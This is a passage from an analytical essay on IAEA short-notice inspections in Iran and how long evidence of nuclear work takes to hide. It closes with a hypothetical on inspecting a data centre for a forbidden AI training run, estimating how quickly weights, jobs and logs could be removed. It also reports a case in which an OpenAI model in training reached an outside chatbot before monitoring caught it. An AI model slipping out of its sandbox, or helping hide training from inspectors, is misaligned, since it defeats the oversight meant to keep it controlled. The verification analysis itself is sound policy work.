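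The two sides also disagree about the containers. Iran says it dismantled all of them at the site and sent the scrap to a smelter, which it invited the Agency to visit. The Agency was willing to go but pointed out that a visit would not explain the particles or show where the contents were. The Agency believes that some containers were moved intact to an unknown location in 2018.

### Notices for Varamin and Marivan

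The other two locations, Varamin and Marivan, provided the clearest test of the 24-hour rule. Varamin was a suspected uranium-processing plant. Marivan, near Abadeh, was an explosives test ground with a separate support area. The Agency located both sites by matching photographs taken on the ground with satellite images. At Marivan, the distinctive shapes of the mountains helped.

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (3 March 2020), the Agency sent Iran questions about Varamin on 9 August 2019 and about Marivan on 21 August. Iran did not answer, even after three reminders. On 26 January 2020 the Agency requested access to Varamin for 28 January, and the next day it requested access to Marivan for 30 January. These notice periods, two and three days, were longer than the protocol required.

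Iran replied orally on 27 January that it was "unable" to provide access to either place. On 31 January the Agency complained that Iran had not offered the substitute that the protocol required.

### Iran's legal objections

Iran set out its objections in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 8 June 2020 received from the Permanent Mission* (2020). One was that the matter was closed, because the Board had ended its consideration of Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015 as part of that year's nuclear deal. Iran refused to answer what it regarded as the same allegations again. The IAEA replied that its requests rested on the safeguards agreement and the protocol and were separate from its monitoring of the deal.

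Iran also disputed the evidence, saying the Agency had presented only copies of papers that foreign intelligence services had fabricated. It argued that a country outside the NPT could not use the treaty system to accuse a member. Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, names the country as Israel and warns of an illegitimate precedent. The Agency answered that it puts all its information, for every state, through "an extensive and rigorous corroboration process".

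Iran also made a more technical objection. It argued that the Agency could use access to an undeclared location only to resolve a question about the information Iran had declared, and must not link such a visit directly to the absence of undeclared material.

This last argument is weak, because Iran accepted in the same note that the question could concern the completeness of its declarations, and a state's declarations are incomplete if they leave out a uranium plant. The objection to foreign intelligence is stronger, since a rival government could use forged papers to get inspectors sent into military sites. Inspectors can guard against this by corroborating the intelligence, and here the evidence held up reasonably well. They recognised the landscape and remaining buildings from the photographs, and the samples from both places contained uranium. Iran later called the photographs of the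 Marivan bunkers "fabricated".

In a letter of 2 June 2020, Iran said it was willing to satisfy the requests and asked the Agency not to call its position on such a "non-urgent issue" a denial. The Agency called it a denial anyway, pointing out that Iran had kept inspectors out for more than four months. On 19 June the Board called on Iran to provide prompt access, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

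The dispute ended with a political agreement. On 26 August the Agency's new Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Salehi, by then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, issued a joint statement in Tehran. Iran was "voluntarily" providing access (IAEA, 2020). In return, the Agency stated that, on the information it then had, it had no further questions for Iran and no further requests to visit undeclared locations. By calling the access voluntary, Iran avoided conceding that it was obliged to open the two places, although the Agency still regards Iran's earlier refusal as a breach of the protocol.

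### What the inspectors found

Inspectors entered Marivan on 27 August 2020, the day after the joint statement, so Iran could arrange a visit within about a day once it decided to allow one. They entered Varamin on 28 September. The Agency's February 2025 report dates the Varamin sampling to August, but an Agency statement of 30 September 2020, quoted by RFE/RL, supports the September date.

At Varamin the samples contained man-made particles of natural uranium, more than 16 years after Iran had demolished most of the buildings and scraped the ground. The Agency concluded that Varamin had been a pilot plant that processed uranium ore into oxide between 1999 and 2003, and possibly made small amounts of the compounds needed for enrichment. It also reported that when the operators cleared the plant, they sorted the equipment by contamination and importance and packed it into 13 shipping containers,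 five of which they classed as essential. One of these held several small cylinders for uranium gas.

The Agency believes that the containers eventually went to Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018. Samples from Varamin and Turquzabad supported this. Iran said that Varamin had made sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, but the Agency found that neither the satellite images nor the samples supported this explanation. Iran also suggested sabotage again, but the Agency found that Iran had provided no evidence for it.

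Demolition in the support area at Marivan began in July 2019, immediately after the Agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. The Agency asked Iran to stop on 17 July, but the work continued until December. Samples from the support area still contained particles of depleted uranium.

The inspectors were less successful at the test ground. They could not enter the control bunker during their visit, and it disappeared between December 2020 and January 2021. Iran said it had demolished the bunkers after unknown people looted them, and that they had sheltered a bomb-disposal unit. The Agency did not find the shelter explanation credible, because people at a large open-air range can protect themselves by standing far enough away.

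Iran said a private buyer had demolished the support buildings in 2019 to recover the metal, and suggested that the uranium might have come from another country's mining there decades earlier. The Agency considered this explanation possible and in May 2023 stopped treating the particles as an outstanding issue, but it noted that depleted uranium can also be used in neutron sources. The Agency still holds that Iran carried out several explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with a full-scale hemispherical implosion system.

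### The delays beside the 24-hour rule

The actual intervals were much longer than the protocol's one-day minimum.

| Location | First allegation or IAEA approach | Sanitization or alteration | Entry | Days from first allegation or approach to entry | Days from access request to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric | First visit in March 2003 | March to August 2003 | Sampling in August 2003 | About 150 | No right of access |
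| Lavisan-Shian | May 2003 | December 2003 to March 2004 | 28 June 2004 | About 400 | A few weeks at most |
| Turquzabad | 27 September 2018 | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | 148 | At most 52 |
| Marivan | 17 July 2019 | July to December 2019; bunker removed by January 2021 | 27 August 2020 | 407 | 213 |
| Varamin | 9 August 2019 | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | 416 | 246 |

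The 52 days for Turquzabad are counted from the start of January 2019, the month the Agency first raised the matter with Iran. For Marivan and Varamin, the days in the last column are counted from the day of the formal notice.

Iran refused access to Marivan and Varamin for seven or eight months, which made the 24-hour notice period irrelevant there and gave Iran time for further cleaning. But access within 24 hours would not have saved most of the evidence. The demolition of Marivan's support area ended in December 2019, a month before the Agency gave notice, and Varamin had been empty for over 15 years. At Turquzabad, the first items were removed before Netanyahu named the site.

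Marivan is the one case where earlier action by the Agency might have changed what inspectors saw. The Agency knew on 17 July 2019 that demolition was under way but did not request access for another 194 days. In urgent cases the protocol lets the Agency request access without first waiting for answers, and a demolition in progress seems a good reason to do so. Iran would quite possibly have refused in July, as it did in January, but it would have had to refuse during the demolition.

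The Agency had some reason to be cautious. It had taken months to corroborate the allegation about Turquzabad, and a visit that found nothing would have strengthened Iran's claim that the evidence was false. But the months the Agency spent checking its information also gave Iran time to clean the site.

Iran may also have had warning of some subjects before the Agency wrote to it about them. In May 2025 the Agency said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors planned to ask at coming inspections.

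### Why particles survive demolition

Cleaning a building removes most of the uranium dust in it, but the few particles that remain can be enough to analyse. A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre across, too small to see, weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram and contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. A mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass, can measure which isotopes are present in a particle that size.

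One milligram of such dust would contain about 170 million particles. If cleaners removed 99.99 per cent of them, 17,000 would remain. Air currents, shoes and moving equipment carry the dust into cracks, drains and surrounding soil. Demolition breaks up the contaminated surfaces and can spread the dust further. Little of it disappears with time, because uranium dioxide dissolves slowly in ordinary conditions and uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years.

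Traces are therefore likely to survive a clean-up, but not certain to. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran removed the rubble and levelled the ground, and the samples showed nothing. Removing the building and the topsoil is much more likely to eliminate traces than washing the floor, but it takes weeks or months and is visible to satellites. Satellite images drew attention to Lavisan-Shian, though they could not show what had happened inside the buildings.

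The mix of isotopes in a surviving particle shows whether the uranium was natural, depleted or enriched, and impurities can indicate the stage of processing. The isotope uranium-236 is especially useful because it forms in reactors and barely exists in nature, so uranium that contains it has usually been mixed with reactor material.

This helped the Agency connect Turquzabad with the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. The laboratory had made its uranium metal almost entirely from a compound imported from a single foreign supplier. The compound had characteristic proportions of the isotopes uranium-234 and uranium-236, and some of the Turquzabad particles had the same proportions. The Agency concluded that material from the laboratory's experiments, or equipment contaminated with it, had been in the yard.

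The Agency could not tell from the particles where the containers had gone. The low-enriched uranium particles at Turquzabad must have come from somewhere other than Varamin, which had not enriched uranium, and in 2025 the Agency still had no assessment of where.

### How much uranium was missing

Particles are also a poor guide to quantity. A gram of uranium in a badly sealed box may leave more dust than a tonne in clean cylinders, and the number of particles inspectors collect depends on where they swipe. The Agency had to return to ordinary material accounting to determine amounts.

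In 2003 Iran declared the uranium metal experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, and the Agency sealed the leftover metal and waste. Inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the waste, so they relied on Iran's figure. In March 2022 Iran dissolved 302.7 kilograms of this material at its conversion plant in Isfahan, which allowed inspectors to measure the uranium in it.

The solution contained less uranium-236 than it should have because natural uranium from another source, which contained no uranium-236, had diluted the laboratory's material. The amount of dilution shows how much uranium came from each source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank held 300 kilograms of uranium and the proportion of uranium-236 was nine-tenths of that in the laboratory's material. Then 270 kilograms would have come from the laboratory and 30 kilograms from elsewhere. If Iran had declared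 that all 300 kilograms came from the laboratory, 30 kilograms of the laboratory's uranium would be unaccounted for.

Iran said the extra uranium had been in the tank from earlier work, which was common at the plant. This did not explain the shortfall in the laboratory's own material. The material had been under seal from 2003 until 2022, so the Agency concluded that Iran's original declaration was wrong by far more than measurement error could explain. Iran submitted corrected accounts in February 2024 but withdrew them that October, saying the Agency's calculations were incorrect.

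The Agency had earlier assessed that about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal was available at Lavisan-Shian. The missing material implies that Iran had more. The Agency cannot say whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it outside safeguards. These small quantities of natural uranium matter as evidence of undeclared work, though they would not make a bomb by themselves.

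### The end of access

A notice period applies only while a state accepts the visits. In a letter of 15 February 2021, quoted in IAEA (2021), Iran listed the protocol first among the measures it would end on 23 February. A month earlier, the Agency had sent Iran the sampling results from Varamin and Marivan. Those results were probably not the main reason for Iran's decision, which it placed in the context of the 2015 deal and a law its parliament had passed. But the inspectors could no longer use complementary access to follow up the results.

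The Agency kept asking questions under the safeguards agreement. By 2025 it had concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It had no credible indication that such a programme still existed. That June, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran's attempts to sanitize the locations had impeded the Agency's work. Iran replied in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that no credible evidence showed that the outstanding issues posed any proliferation risk.

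On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared locations amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The Agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

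The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026) describes the events that followed. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran.

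On 6 February 2026 the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The Agency asked to check the material as soon as possible. Iran referred to the military attacks and repeated its position that normal safeguards were impossible in practice and had no legal basis under the circumstances. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency once more stopped its work there.

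Inspectors returned on 1–3 June 2026, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the Agency had no access to any outside Bushehr during the period covered by the June report. It could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, and it did not know the exact location of a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan. In his 8 June statement (IAEA, 2026), Grossi said the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the facilities attacked in 2025, meaning that it could no longer track the material through an unbroken record of seals, cameras and measurements.

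Two days later the Board voted by 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand all the access the Agency needs to verify Iran's declared material and facilities. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), deals mainly with the basic safeguards agreement, which still binds Iran. By then the Agency had made no complementary access visits in Iran for more than five years.

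## The 2015 dispute over 24 days: how much warning defeats an inspection

Iran kept inspectors out of Marivan and Varamin for seven to eight months in 2020, although five years earlier it had accepted a procedure meant to settle such disputes in 24 days. The procedure was part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In Washington, the 24-day limit became a major objection to the deal. Critics said Iran could clean a building in that time, and the Obama administration replied that inspectors would still find traces. Both sides had to estimate how long it takes to hide nuclear work, which the field trials of the 1990s had not tested.

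### Fourteen days, then seven, then three

Section Q of the deal's first annex, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2015), set out the procedure for locations that Iran had not declared.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for clarification | None |
| If the answer does not resolve the concern, the IAEA requests access in writing, with reasons, and the two sides try to agree on access or an alternative | 14 days from the request |
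| If they fail, the members of the Joint Commission advise on the "necessary means", by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight | 7 days |
| Iran carries out the necessary means | 3 days |

The Joint Commission consisted of the six powers, Iran and the European Union. As Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out, Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision without a Western member's support. But the "necessary means" did not have to include a visit, so even a favourable vote might not get inspectors inside.

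Section Q was "without prejudice" to the Additional Protocol, so the Agency could still request access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice on a site where it was already working. Ernest Moniz, the US Energy Secretary, told senators in his *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Armed Services* (2015) that the deal "does not change that baseline". The 24 days mattered only if Iran resisted. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that the protocol sets no deadline for resolving a refusal. The deal therefore capped a delay that could otherwise have gone on indefinitely.

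Many in Congress had expected more. In April 2015 Moniz had spoken of "anywhere, anytime access", but in July the Secretary of State, John Kerry, said that no such standard existed in arms control. In *Verification in Iran*, Hibbs and Persbo (2015) agreed with officials who said that unrestricted inspections were possible only under military occupation. Iranian negotiators had wanted months of notice, according to *Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts* (The New York Times, 2015).

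Critics also disputed the figure of 24 days. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* put the delay at up to 54 days, because Iran could defy the commission and go through another 30 days of dispute resolution before facing a penalty. The Hudson Institute's *Iran Inspections in 24 Days Not Even Close* counted 63 or even 78 days, plus several stages with no time limit.

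The first of these open-ended stages was the request for clarification. If Iran took three weeks to answer and then met every deadline, it would have 45 days' warning. Senator Bob Corker objected that the request would also reveal the Agency's suspicions. "So you're signaling to Iran what you're looking for," he told The New York Times. The Additional Protocol has the same weakness but, unlike Section Q, it lets the Agency skip the request in urgent cases.

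### What became of the procedure

The Agency based its 2020 requests for access to Marivan and Varamin on the safeguards agreement and the protocol, so section Q's deadlines did not apply. The delay was about nine times as long as the 24 days at one site and about ten times as long at the other.

Section Q might not have helped by then anyway. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018, leaving Britain, France, Germany and the European Union with four votes in the Joint Commission. They would have needed Russia or China to reach five.

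Section Q is now defunct in practice. According to Davenport's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), Iran initially kept to the deal's limits after the American withdrawal but later resumed prohibited work. The earlier UN sanctions came back into force on 28 September 2025 at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Iran maintains that the resolution endorsing the deal and all its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025 (Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025)).

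Nothing has replaced it. In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an initial agreement to end their war, which called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press (*US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). President Trump said Iran had also accepted inspections, but Iran said it had made no decision (Sim, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*, 2026).

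In November Iran told the Agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). According to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

### What Iran could have hidden in 24 days

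Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the IAEA, accepted that a sizeable facility "cannot simply be erased in three weeks' time without leaving traces". He was more worried about small workshops, such as one making uranium components for a bomb. That work needs only about 200 square metres, he said in the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*. He estimated that Iran could remove the equipment in one or two nights and use the remaining time to lay new floors, retile the walls, paint the ceiling and take out the ventilation.

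The comparison with a home is loose, because a decorator does not have to remove every microscopic particle. But Heinonen had dealt with Iran's earlier concealment, and other experts shared his concern. David Albright thought Iran might be able to clear away a small centrifuge plant or evidence of high-explosive experiments.

Moniz replied that Iran could paint the floors and do whatever else it wanted, and inspectors would still find evidence of nuclear activity. An Energy Department official told The New York Times that cleaning up after uranium work was "like trying to get all the grease off your car" after 100,000 miles.

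Both sides cited Kalaye Electric, the Tehran workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges. Moniz pointed out that samples taken there revealed nuclear activity after a six-month delay, during which Iran had tried hard to remove the evidence. Heinonen pointed out that the renovated parts of the workshop showed no trace of enrichment, and that the uranium turned up in parts Iran had not renovated. He expected Iran to have better plans ready if it cheated again.

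These accounts are compatible, because the renovation worked where Iran carried it out, but Iran did not renovate everything. The length of the work matters more for the 24-day debate, and the sources conflict on it. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Iran renovated the site during a two-week delay. About five months passed between the first visit and the sampling, so the whole delay was longer than that, but the renovation itself may have taken two weeks or less. If so, Iran could have repeated it more thoroughly within 24 days.

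Later evidence mostly supports Moniz. Uranium particles survived at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan after months of clearing or demolition. But the Agency sampled these places only because it had learned where they were, and a successfully hidden workshop would not appear in the record. In 2015, Hibbs and Persbo were also highly confident that sampling would detect uranium that Iran had handled in any quantity, provided the Agency knew where to look.

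Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator, took a middle position. He would have preferred a limit shorter than 24 days, but thought that evidence of more significant secret activity would probably be harder to remove in that time.

### Work that involves no nuclear material

Einhorn's rule applies well to the production of bomb material but poorly to bomb design. An enrichment plant is large and contaminates its surroundings. A computer model of an implosion may fit on a drive that someone can carry out in a pocket, and it leaves no particles for inspectors to swipe. Mechanical tests of centrifuges that have never held uranium fall between these two cases, as do explosive tests that use another metal in place of uranium. Hibbs and Persbo thought that Iran might remove a few uncontaminated centrifuges and leave nothing for sampling to detect.

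Some of this work eventually uses nuclear material. The Energy Department official conceded that Iran might initially hide its work on explosive triggers, but said that later tests would use uranium and spread it "all over the place". The depleted uranium at Marivan may be an example. Computer modelling does not contaminate a building at any stage.

The Bipartisan Policy Center considered weapons research the most likely use of a secret Iranian site, because it offered the largest advance at the smallest risk. *Inspections and Monitoring* agrees that such work is the hardest to detect but regards the production of nuclear material as the more fundamental constraint. A state with a finished design still cannot build a bomb without enriched uranium, and producing that uranium requires the kind of plant that cannot be erased in 24 days.

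This was a strong defence in 2015, when the deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. It is weaker now that the Agency cannot account for about 440 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Iran would still need to enrich that material a little further to reach weapons grade, but it has already done much of the work that requires a large plant. It could do more of the remaining work in the small workshops that worried Heinonen.

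### Comparing warning time with cleaning time

To hide evidence, a state must finish cleaning before inspectors enter and leave no trace that they can detect. At Kalaye, Iran had enough time but left traces. At Falluja in 1991, Iraq might have left no trace by moving its equipment far away, but inspectors arrived while the convoy was leaving. Cleaning can also give a state away if a satellite or an informant observes it.

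The table below applies the two conditions to several kinds of evidence. Its columns show the total warning time, which can be much longer than the notice period. Results based on an assumed cleaning time are also assumptions.

| Evidence | Time needed to hide it | 2 hours | 24 hours | 24 days | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document or computer drive | Minutes (assumed) | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
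| Movable machine that never held uranium | One or two nights (Heinonen) | Probably found | Uncertain | Hidden | Hidden |
| Workshop that never held uranium | Less than three weeks to empty and renovate (Heinonen) | Found | Probably found, perhaps half empty | Hidden | Hidden |
| Workshop that processed uranium | Less than three weeks to renovate (Heinonen); about three months to demolish, as at Lavisan-Shian | Found | Traces found | Traces probably found | Uncertain |
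| Large enrichment plant | More than three weeks (Heinonen, Einhorn); several months to strip (assumed) | Found | Found | Found | Traces probably found |

"Hidden" means inspectors looking around and taking samples would find nothing. They might still discover a gap in the records or learn something from an employee. The result for the uranium workshop is uncertain because sampling at Varamin and Lavisan-Shian gave opposite results.

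A shorter notice period changes the outcome only for evidence that takes longer to hide than the new period but less than the old one. Cutting the warning from 24 hours to two makes the biggest difference for a machine, and for equipment that a workshop's operators could remove overnight. Cutting it from 24 days to 24 hours makes the biggest difference for a workshop that never held uranium. Neither change affects the outcome for a document, which can be hidden within two hours, or for a large plant, which can't be hidden even in 24 days.

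Short notice can also limit secret work that inspectors never find. A team that must be able to clear its workshop overnight cannot easily bolt down heavy machines or run a process that takes days to shut down. It might have to keep its equipment on wheels and its files in one place, and stop work whenever inspectors enter the country. These precautions would slow the programme even if inspectors never visited the site, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

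### The chance that inspectors come at all

The length of notice matters only if inspectors choose the right building. Suppose a country has 100 eligible buildings, one of which contains a secret workshop, and the Agency visits five different buildings a year at random. The workshop has a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any year, and about a 40 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.95^10).

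A larger programme is easier to catch. If it occupied three of the 100 buildings, inspectors would have about a 14 per cent chance of entering at least one of them in a year, and about a 79 per cent chance over ten years. A crash programme that finished in a year would face only the 14 per cent chance.

A visit may also fail because the state has cleaned the building in time. If *s* is the yearly chance of a visit and *d* the chance that a visit exposes the work, the chance of exposure over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ.

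| Visits a year among 100 buildings | Chance that a visit exposes the work | Chance of exposure over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |

Ten visits a year that each have a 50% chance of success are as good as five that always succeed, so the Agency could make up for long notice by making more visits, which would take little extra field time. But more visits do not help when *d* is close to zero, as it is for a document.

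Real inspectors do not choose at random, so a suspicious building on a declared site should have a better chance of a visit than the average building. An undeclared location is not on any list of 100, and its chance of a random visit is practically zero. *Inspections and Monitoring* therefore calls intelligence "the key", and information from an agency such as the CIA the most likely trigger for a section Q request.

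Under section Q, the consequences of a confrontation could also have reduced the number of visits. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that inspectors would hesitate to pursue weak leads because the only penalty for refusal was to restore UN sanctions and effectively end the deal. "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed," it wrote. It also thought intelligence services would share less information if the Agency had to give Iran the basis for its suspicions. The procedure was meant to improve *d* in the formula by limiting delay, but it might have lowered *s*.

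### What inspection games add

These calculations assume that the state does not react to the inspectors. Game theorists model its reactions in what are called inspection games. In the simplest version, deterrence depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that the state is caught, its gain *G* from an undiscovered programme and its loss *L* if inspectors expose it. If compliance is worth zero, the state does better on average by cheating when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*.

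If *p* is 40 per cent, as in the first row of the table above, a state that weighs only these outcomes will comply if the loss is more than 1.5 times the gain. If cleaning defeats half of the visits, *p* falls to 22 per cent, and the loss must be about 3.5 times the gain. Longer warning thus requires heavier penalties, and a government that believes a bomb will ensure its survival may find no available penalty heavy enough.

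Inspectors with a limited number of visits must also decide when to use them, because a state can wait for a good moment to cheat. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem in 1962. In a small example, the inspector has one visit to use in either of two periods, and the state knows in the second period whether the visit has already been used. A successful violation is worth 1 to the state, a detected violation is worth −1, and compliance is worth 0.

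If the inspector tosses a coin to choose the period, the state can wait through the first. Half the time the inspector will have used the only visit by then, leaving the state free to cheat in the second, so by waiting it gains ½ on average. The inspector does better to visit in the first period only a third of the time. The state then gains ⅓ on average whether it cheats immediately or waits, and it cannot do better.

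The example shows why an inspector should not use up a known quota of visits early. The IAEA partly avoids this problem because it sets no public quota for each country, so a state cannot be sure that the year's visits are over. A state can still exploit predictable habits, such as never returning to a building within a year. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) describes how the Agency's reform plans aimed to make the timing, location and activities of inspections unpredictable. Two-hour notice can make timing and location harder to predict, but only if inspectors sometimes use it where the state does not expect them.

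Keeping the overall frequency of visits secret can make inspections less effective. In 1966 Michael Maschler, an Israeli mathematician, showed that an inspector who can commit publicly to an inspection strategy may do better than one who keeps it secret. A rational state complies if everyone knows that the chance of getting caught is just high enough to make cheating worse than complying. If the inspector makes no commitment, the state may gamble that inspections will become lax once it appears to be behaving well. In such models, the inspector does best by announcing the probability of an inspection while keeping the date and building secret.

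The IAEA could follow this advice only in part, because a fixed public rate of random visits might breach the protocol's ban on mechanistic verification.

### Deterrence is hard to observe

All these models need values for *G* and *L* that no government reveals, and their predictions about deterrence are hard to check. If inspectors made five visits a year for ten years and found nothing, their record would look the same whether the visits had deterred the government, the government had never wanted a weapon, or it had hidden its work successfully.

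A visit that finds nothing is some evidence that there is no secret work. If analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that a building contains a secret workshop, and a visit would expose it half the time, finding nothing lowers their estimate to about 5 per cent. If long warning means that a visit would expose it only a tenth of the time, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent. Short notice therefore makes an empty building more reassuring, although the calculation does not show why the building was empty.

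Tax authorities can measure deterrence by warning randomly chosen taxpayers of an audit and comparing what they report with what other taxpayers report. The IAEA cannot run a similar experiment because it cannot assign access rights to governments at random. Comparing states that have an Additional Protocol with states that do not would be misleading, because governments choose whether to accept one, and those with something to hide have more reason to refuse.

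The remaining evidence is indirect. South Korea's disclosure in 2004 suggests that the prospect of sampling can change how officials deal with past work. Hibbs and Persbo observe that states seeking weapons have largely avoided using safeguarded facilities to develop them, which suggests that inspections discourage cheating there. But inspections may only move the work to undeclared locations, as in Iraq.

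## A data centre given two hours' or a day's notice

In the debate over Iran, estimates of the time needed to hide nuclear work ranged from a night or two for a few machines to months for an enrichment plant. A company that had secretly trained a forbidden AI model could remove the most important evidence in minutes. No international agreement limits AI training yet, so the case below is hypothetical.

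Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks in a data centre, a building with its own large power supply and cooling. The same chips can also be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' questions.

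Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A company has declared a 100-megawatt data centre and says it uses the site only for inference. An international inspectorate suspects that the company has been training a model there for the past 40 days.

### What 100 megawatts can run

The power supply determines roughly how many chips the building can hold. Nautilus' *GPU Density Benchmarks 2026*, published by a data-centre vendor, gives a power draw of 1,200 watts for one of Nvidia's liquid-cooled B200 chips and 120 to 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the other parts of the servers multiply the chips' consumption by 1.53, networking and management equipment by another 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4. Together these multiply it by 2.44, so the site needs about 2.9 kilowatts for each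 chip. A 100-megawatt site can therefore hold about 34,000 chips in 475 racks.

By Nvidia's specifications, each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit number format. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that developers use this format for most of the largest training runs. If the company achieves an assumed 40 per cent of the specified speed, the whole site performs 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day. It would cross the limit after 17 days and reach 2.35 × 10²⁶ operations after 40.

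At this rate, the company could add operations equal to 6 per cent of the limit in 24 hours, or 0.5 per cent in two hours. Neither amount would advance the forbidden run much. The notice period matters mainly because of what the company could remove before inspectors arrive.

### The order in which evidence disappears

An operator with something to hide would stop the running job first. As part of the safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has built a central system for stopping models on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. It covers inference in research, including the output that models generate during some kinds of training. Other training jobs may take a different amount of time to stop, but they are very unlikely to need two hours.

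People can take longer to stop a job than the machinery does. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours after that. Its staff first had to work out what was happening, whereas a guilty operator given notice of an inspection already knows what to stop.

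The weights would take slightly longer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes (16,000 gigabits), which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry out of the building in 160 seconds. A full snapshot, which also includes the data needed to resume training, might be seven times as large and take 19 minutes. A hundred such snapshots would take 31 hours, more than either notice period, but the company needs to copy only the latest and can delete the rest.

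Data centres also keep logs of who started each job and how many chips it used. If the operator controls the logs, it can delete them in minutes, although it may overlook copies in backups. Faking a complete set of logs is harder because they have to agree with bills, emails and other companies' records. A day's notice gives the operator much more time to do this than two hours' notice.

Employees remember a large project for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that developers listed for three earlier models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Keeping so many people quiet would be difficult, but a company might involve only a small, trusted group, and teams may shrink as AI systems take over engineering work. The developers may also work in another country, and the technicians on site may know little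 about what the chips are computing. With a day's notice, managers could agree on a story with the people the inspectors were likely to meet.

The equipment is much harder to move. If each chip has one cable to the wider network and a worker can remove a cable in a minute, 50 workers would need about 11 hours to remove all 34,000. The racks weigh more than a tonne each. If a crew needs two hours to disconnect one and load it onto a lorry, 20 crews would need about two days to remove all 475. At ten racks to a lorry, the racks would fill about 48 lorries, and the building and its electrical substation would still be there. Epoch AI's cost estimates put the value of the removed equipment at nearly $1.9 billion.

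| Evidence | Time to remove or falsify it | After 2 hours | After 24 hours | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running job | 35 seconds to halt model output (OpenAI) | Gone | Gone | What the chips are doing at that moment |
| Weights | 3 minutes to move; 19 for a full snapshot | Gone | Gone | The forbidden model itself |
| Operator's own logs | Minutes to delete; hours or days to forge (assumed) | Deleted, probably with gaps | Possibly replaced by a false set | Which jobs ran, when and on how many chips |
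| Staff knowledge | Years to fade; hours to agree on a story (assumed) | Mostly intact | Intact, but with rehearsed answers | Who trained what, and why |
| Network wiring | 11 hours for 50 workers (assumed) | Mostly in place | Possibly gone | Whether the chips could work on one large job |
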